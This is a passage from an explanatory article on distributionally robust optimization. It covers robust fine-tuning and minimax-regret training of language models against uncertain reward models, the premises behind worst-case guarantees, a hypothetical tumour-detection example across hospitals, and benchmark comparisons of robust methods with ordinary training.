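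| Test | No opponent | Chi-square ball | Kullback–Leibler ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 73.2% | **78.7%** | 77.3% |
| School arithmetic in Spanish | 66.0% | 66.8% | **67.6%** |
| Competition mathematics | 18.0% | **22.4%** | 18.8% |
| Graduate-level science | 26.3% | **27.3%** | 26.3% |

The ambiguity set can't explain these gains. It contains only reweightings of the spans in the current training batch, so Spanish questions lie outside it whatever its radius. School arithmetic, the test closest to the training data, improved most, and its Spanish version improved much less. When Jin and colleagues trained and tested on the same arithmetic collection, the opponent produced no gain.

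Each result also comes from a single training run. The 4.4-point gain on the 500-problem competition test amounts to 22 problems and has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the two scores are independent. On a hard coding test, the Kullback–Leibler version scored 40.5%, the same as ordinary fine-tuning on example solutions.

### Regret instead of value

Wang, Liu and Blanchet treat the rewards as uncertain. Their ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball of distributions over reward functions, centred on the learned one. A distribution affects a policy's expected reward only through the mean reward it gives each answer, so for each prompt the ball reduces to all lists of rewards whose absolute differences from the learned rewards sum to at most δ.

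Let r̂ᵢ be the learned reward of answer i and πᵢ the policy's probability of giving it. The opponent in ordinary DRO spends the whole budget on lowering the reward of the likeliest answer, so the worst expected reward is

Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ − δ max πᵢ.

Wang and colleagues instead minimize the worst-case regret, the shortfall from the policy that would have been best under the same true rewards. This comes to

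δ + max over i of (r̂ᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢr̂ᵢ.

Suppose three answers have learned rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2.

| Policy | Probabilities | Worst expected reward | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the learned rewards | 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DRO | 50%, 50%, 0% | **1.50** | 1.50 |
| Minimax regret | 75%, 25%, 0% | 1.25 | **0.75** |

DRO splits its choices evenly because its penalty depends only on the largest probability, whichever answer has it. DRO ignores the possibility that the first answer is even better than it looks. If that answer's true reward is 5, the even split earns 3.5, while the minimax-regret policy earns 4.25. This is why Wang and colleagues consider DRO too pessimistic.

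Their main theorem comparing the two assumes that the true rewards rank the answers in the same order as the learned ones. The minimax-regret policy then has an expected true reward at least as high as DRO's. If the learned rewards in the example are exactly right, minimax regret earns 2.75 and DRO earns 2.5. Under the same assumption, however, always giving the top-ranked answer does at least as well as either, and in the example it earns 3. The theorem therefore shows that minimax regret gives up no more reward than DRO when no protection was needed. It doesn't cover the errors that a policy exploits most, where a bad answer outranks a good one. If the second answer in the example were really the better one, DRO's even split would earn the most of the three.

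In practice nobody can list every possible answer, so the algorithm builds on *group relative policy optimization*, which samples several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The robust version adds a bonus that is largest for answers with high scores and low probabilities. The reward model is likely to be more accurate near the policy's starting point, so the budget δ grows as the policy moves away from that point.

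The experiment trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters against one reward model and evaluated it with a second, "gold" reward model. The two reward models ranked 85.7% of answer pairs the same way. Gold scores were measured as improvement over the starting policy. The highest gold score, averaged over five runs, was 1.43 for minimax regret, 1.27 for group relative policy optimization without the bonus, and 0.79 for DRO. A simpler version of the regret method, which gave the whole bonus to one sampled answer, reached 1.17.

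DRO therefore did worse here than non-robust training, which is a warning against applying it to rewards without a benchmark. The case for the regret method is weaker because the gold score comes from another reward model, not from people, and Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to set the initial δ and tune the method. A developer without such a model wouldn't know when the score had peaked. The policy was also one-sixteenth the size of the one Jin and colleagues trained, and neither experiment shows how these methods would perform on a leading developer's largest models.

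## What a worst-case guarantee does and does not promise

Developers who train a model for the worst case usually hope to conclude that it will perform acceptably once people use it. That conclusion depends on five premises:

1. The distribution encountered in use lies in the ambiguity set.
2. A low worst-case risk on the training sample implies a low worst-case risk in the population the sample came from.
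3. The lowest achievable worst-case risk is low enough.
4. The loss measures what matters, and training comes close to minimizing it.
5. The protection is worth its cost in ordinary conditions.

The first four give a chain of inequalities:

risk in use ≤ worst-case risk over the set ≤ worst-case risk on the sample + sampling error ≤ acceptable limit.

Premise 5 matters because a model trained by ERM may also perform acceptably, and do better most of the time. If any of the first four premises is false, the robust model may still work, but the guarantee is no longer a reason to expect it to.

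### Four hospitals and a new scanner

A hypothetical model looks for tumours in photographs of tissue from four hospitals. To keep the arithmetic simple, it uses only the darkness of each image and reports a tumour when this exceeds a cut-off. Half the images show tumours. Darkness is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 10 for healthy tissue and 14 for tumours. The hospitals' scanners, however, add 0, 0.4, 0.6 and 1 to every reading.

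The best cut-off would be 12 for the first hospital and 13 for the fourth. Minimizing the highest error rate among the four gives a cut-off of 12.5, with an error rate of 3.7% at those two hospitals and 2.3% at the others. A fifth hospital then uses the model with a new scanner that adds 3 to each reading. Healthy tissue there averages 13, so the model misclassifies 69% of it as tumours, and its overall error rate is 34.6%.

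Real models can fail in much the same way. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collected ten data sets with realistic distribution shifts. One of them, Camelyon17, contains tissue images from five hospitals. An ERM model correctly classified 93.2% of new images from its training hospitals but only 70.3% of images from a hospital it had not seen. Group DRO's accuracy at the unseen hospital was 68.4%, and the gap from ERM is small compared with the variation between training runs.

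### Does the set contain the new distribution?

The 3.7% limit holds for every mixture of images from the four hospitals, so it is useful if only the mixture changes. For instance, Konti and colleagues point out that doctors may order different combinations of tests as clinical practice evolves, which changes the share of patients in each group. But the limit doesn't apply to the new scanner, because healthy tissue averages 13 in its images, and no mixture of images from the four hospitals has that average.

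Being outside the set isn't always a problem. A scanner that added 0.7 would also produce images that are not a mixture of the old ones, yet the error rate would be only 2.5%. Some worst-case guarantees formally cover in-between cases like this. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) gives one for regression. Suppose an outcome averages x in one hospital, 3x in a second and 2x in a third. A mixture of the first two would have some patients scattered around x and others around 3x, so the third hospital is not a mixture of them. But if the inputs have the same distribution everywhere and the noise has the same variance, a model's mean squared error in the third hospital can't exceed the larger of its errors in the first two, because the squared distance from a prediction to the midpoint of two values is never more than the average of its squared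 distances to the two values.

Fries, Reichstein and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-case low-rank approximations*, prove a guarantee that covers more distributions for *principal component analysis*, which summarizes many measurements by a few combinations that capture as much of their variance as possible. They choose the combinations that do best in the worst of several source domains, such as climate regions. The worst case over all mean-zero distributions whose covariance matrix is a weighted average of the source matrices is then no worse than the worst case over the sources themselves. This holds because the captured variance is linear in the covariance matrix, so at a weighted average it can't fall below the lowest source value. Since the distribution can otherwise have any shape, this set is larger than group DRO's set of mixtures. It still wouldn't include the new scanner, which adds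 3, because the four hospitals' scanners add at most 1 and no weighted average of them can add more.

Many real shifts also change the relation between inputs and labels. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, revised 2025) studied 172 pairs of training and test distributions from eight tabular data sets. Changes in this relation were the most common kind of shift, although machine learning research has concentrated on covariate shift, where the relation stays fixed. The paper also tested 45 methods in 90,000 configurations, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones.

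A divergence ball can in principle include such changes, because the opponent reweights inputs and labels together. But a ball large enough to contain the real change also contains many changes that will never happen, and the model has to be trained for all of them.

It may be better to ask why the relation between the inputs and the outcome changed. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues examined 7,650 pairs of distributions and also found that changes in this relation were more common in tables, whereas changes in the inputs are more common in images. An image usually contains everything needed for the prediction, while a table often lacks a relevant variable.

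In the tumour model, too, the relation between reading and diagnosis differs between hospitals. At the first hospital, a reading of 13 means a 98% chance of a tumour, but with the new scanner it almost certainly means healthy tissue. If each hospital also photographed a blank slide, the model could subtract what that hospital's scanner adds to the reading. The relation would then be the same everywhere, and the error rate would be 2.3% at all five hospitals.

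### From the sample to the population

The radius rules for sampling error mostly concern sets that shrink as data accumulate. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, instead keep the radius fixed, so that the set continues to protect groups nobody has identified. In one of their examples, the data come from normally distributed groups with different centres. If 90% of people are in a group centred on 0 and 10% in a group centred on 10, the ordinary estimate is 1. As the level of CVaR falls towards zero, the robust estimate approaches 5, which makes the larger of the two groups' errors as small as possible, even though the method uses no information about who belongs to which group.

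This protection requires more data. At a CVaR level of 1%, only the worst 100 losses in a sample of 10,000 count towards the average. For other divergence balls, the amount of data needed depends on how fast φ(t) grows when t is large. Duchi and Namkoong prove upper limits on how far the trained model's worst-case risk can be from the lowest possible. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the limits imply the following:

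| Growth of φ(t) | Excess risk shrinks like | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| t² (chi-square) | n^(−1/2) | 4 times as much |
| t^1.5 | n^(−1/3) | 8 times |
| t^1.25 | n^(−1/5) | 32 times |
| t^1.1 | n^(−1/11) | 2,048 times |

When φ grows slowly, the opponent can put very large weights on a few examples without increasing the divergence much. The worst case then depends on rare, very high losses, which a sample may not contain. Duchi and Namkoong also prove that no other method can improve on these rates in general. Typical problems may be easier, since under suitable smoothness conditions the error in the model's parameters eventually shrinks at the usual rate of n^(−1/2).

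When the groups are named, the difficulty is that the smallest one may have few examples. If the tumour model gets 4 of 100 new images from the first hospital wrong, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate there is 8.9%. Several images from one patient would provide less information than the same number from different patients.

The four hospitals are also a small sample. As with yearly shifts, a fifth similar hospital would have a 20% chance of being the worst of the five. The chance is probably higher because the model trained on the other four.

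### When the best worst case is still bad

A larger set could include the new scanner. Suppose a transport ball lets the opponent move every reading by up to 3. The opponent can then make the two classes identical by moving healthy readings up by 2 and tumour readings down by 2. No model can then guarantee an error rate below 50%, which is the rate from calling every image a tumour. The guarantee improves if engineers know that a scanner adds the same amount to every reading.

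| What the guarantee covers | Best cut-off | Guaranteed error rate | Error rate with the new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of the four hospitals | 12.5 | 3.7% | 34.6% |
| Any scanner that adds between 0 and 3 | 13.5 | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| Any movement of each reading by up to 3 | None (always report a tumour) | 50% | 50% |
| Any scanner, after subtracting a blank slide | 12 | **2.3%** | **2.3%** |

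If doctors can accept an error rate of at most 5%, no choice of uncertainty set makes the original model acceptable with the new scanner, but adding another measurement does.

Fries and colleagues give an example in which ordinary principal component analysis, limited to one combination of three measurements, captures none of the variance in one of two domains. The minimax combination captures 36% of the variance in each domain. No other single combination does better in its worst domain, but this one still misses 64%.

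Sometimes a group's high loss has nothing to do with its weight in training. Koh and colleagues used New York police records to predict whether someone stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. Predictions were worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops. Training only on the groups with the worst results didn't reduce the disparities. Koh and colleagues attribute them to noisier data for some groups, possibly because of biased policing, and stress that biased policing needs more than an algorithmic fix.

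### What the loss leaves out

The tumour model's worst-case error rate of 3.7% counts missed tumours and false alarms equally. At the first hospital, the model misses 6.7% of tumours and flags 0.6% of healthy tissue. At the fourth, it misses 0.6% and flags 6.7%. The two hospitals are equally well served under the minimax criterion, but a patient with a tumour would much prefer the fourth. The 3.7% figure also applies only when half the images show tumours. If only 1% do, 87% of the alarms at the fourth hospital are false.

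The label can also measure the wrong thing for the model's purpose. Koh and colleagues mention biased outcome variables as a cause of unequal health care unrelated to distribution shift. For example, a model might predict spending on care when doctors want to know who is ill. Lowering its worst-case loss would not help sick people on whom hospitals have spent little.

Even with the right loss, training may not find a good minimax model. A large network can fit its training data so closely that the group weights hardly matter. Hu and colleagues also proved that if the loss only counts errors, reweighting individual examples may leave the best classifier unchanged.

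Freni and colleagues show how much the implementation can matter. They simulated data from three environments and compared each method's predictions with the true minimax solution. The mean squared distance was 11.9 for a neural network trained by group DRO, 7.0 for an ordinary *random forest* (an average of many decision trees) and 2.2 for a random forest adapted to minimize the same worst-case loss as group DRO. Freni and colleagues designed this simple simulation to illustrate their own method, but Wang and colleagues' much larger study also found that the type of model and the tuning affected performance more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

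Noisy training signals also make DRO unstable. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses worst-case weights to choose the mix of subjects when one model learns from several others. It identifies three such instabilities and draws on robust statistics, including Huber's work, to correct them.

### The cost in ordinary conditions

Raising the cut-off from 12.5 to 13.5 lowers the error rate with the new scanner from 34.6% to 15.4%, but raises the average error rate at the original four hospitals from 3.0% to 8.8%. The change therefore reduces total errors only if more than about 23% of future images come from the new scanner. Minimax is more attractive when nobody can estimate that share, or when a very high error rate at one hospital would be unacceptable however few patients it has.

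Duchi and Namkoong found a similar trade-off in simulations. ERM had the lowest average loss when the test data matched the training data, and the most cautious model had the lowest after a large shift.

Minimax regret gives the same cut-offs as minimax here, because the lowest possible error rate is 2.3% for every scanner. The two rules differ when outcomes are harder to predict at some hospitals than at others. Suppose a model must give a single prediction for length of stay. Stays average 10 days with a standard deviation of 8 at one hospital, which has 90% of the patients, and 20 days with a standard deviation of 2 at another.

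| Rule | Prediction (days) | Squared error, large hospital | Squared error, small hospital | Average over patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average | 11 | **65** | 85 | **67** |
| Minimax | 12 | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Minimax regret | 15 | 89 | **29** | 83 |

Minimax chooses a value close to the large hospital's average because patients' stays there vary so much, whereas minimax regret ignores that unavoidable variation and chooses the midpoint. Freni and colleagues prove that minimax regret's limit on regret, like group DRO's limit on risk, holds for every mixture of the training groups. But minimax regret has the highest average error of the three rules here, so it is a better choice for someone who wants to treat the hospitals equally than for someone who wants to treat the patients equally.

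### Results on natural shifts

Robust training has rarely beaten well-tuned ERM on naturally occurring shifts. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a set of tests in which a model trains on several kinds of image, such as photographs and cartoons, and then classifies a kind it hasn't seen. The paper compared nine methods on seven data sets, using 45,900 trained networks. With settings chosen on data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy and group DRO 65.5%. No method beat ERM by more than one point.

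About three quarters of group DRO's deficit relative to ERM came from one data set, DomainNet, where group DRO scored 33.7% and ERM 41.2%. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) reports a later comparison on five of the data sets. ERM scored higher on all five, averaging 63.3% to group DRO's 60.9%.

A defender of group DRO can reply that DomainBed measures average accuracy on unseen domains, which the method's guarantee does not cover. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* adds that four or six domains are too few to compare worst-case performance meaningfully. WILDS partly answers this objection, because several of its measures focus on the groups where a model does badly.

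| Data set | Measure | ERM without the shift | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Accuracy on the worst group | 92.2% | 56.0% | **70.0%** |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | **32.3%** | 30.8% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | Accuracy for the user at the 10th percentile | 71.9% | **53.8%** | 53.3% |
| iWildCam (wildlife photographs) | F1 score, averaged over species | 47.0 | **31.0** | 23.9 |
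| RxRx1 (cell images) | Average accuracy | 39.8% | **29.9%** | 23.0% |

ERM also had the higher average score on the other five data sets. CivilComments is the only one of the ten in which every test group also appears in the training data. In the others, the test data come from new hospitals, cameras, users or years, so they lie outside the set of mixtures. This pattern is expected if group DRO works when the new distribution is in its set, but one success is weak evidence, and group DRO still got 30% of the worst group wrong there. Two methods designed for other purposes also reached about 66% on CivilComments, which Koh and colleagues attribute to drawing more examples from the minority groups.

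Worst-case methods have done better in some recent work. Fries and colleagues applied theirs to measurements of carbon dioxide, water vapour and energy exchanged between ecosystems and the atmosphere. In each of 20 splits, they trained on five regions of the world and tested on the others. In the median split, the share of variance captured in the worst unseen region was 16.6% higher than with ordinary principal component analysis, while the average share over the training regions was 7.5% lower. This task is much simpler than classifying images, and the covariance matrices of new regions may often lie close to averages of those from the training regions.

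Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call the assumptions behind all such methods, including ERM, untestable, because the developer has no data from the new domain. They add that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. The fifth hospital could likewise label 100 images from its new scanner before relying on the model. It would find about 35 errors, compared with the 4 or so expected at an error rate of 3.7%.
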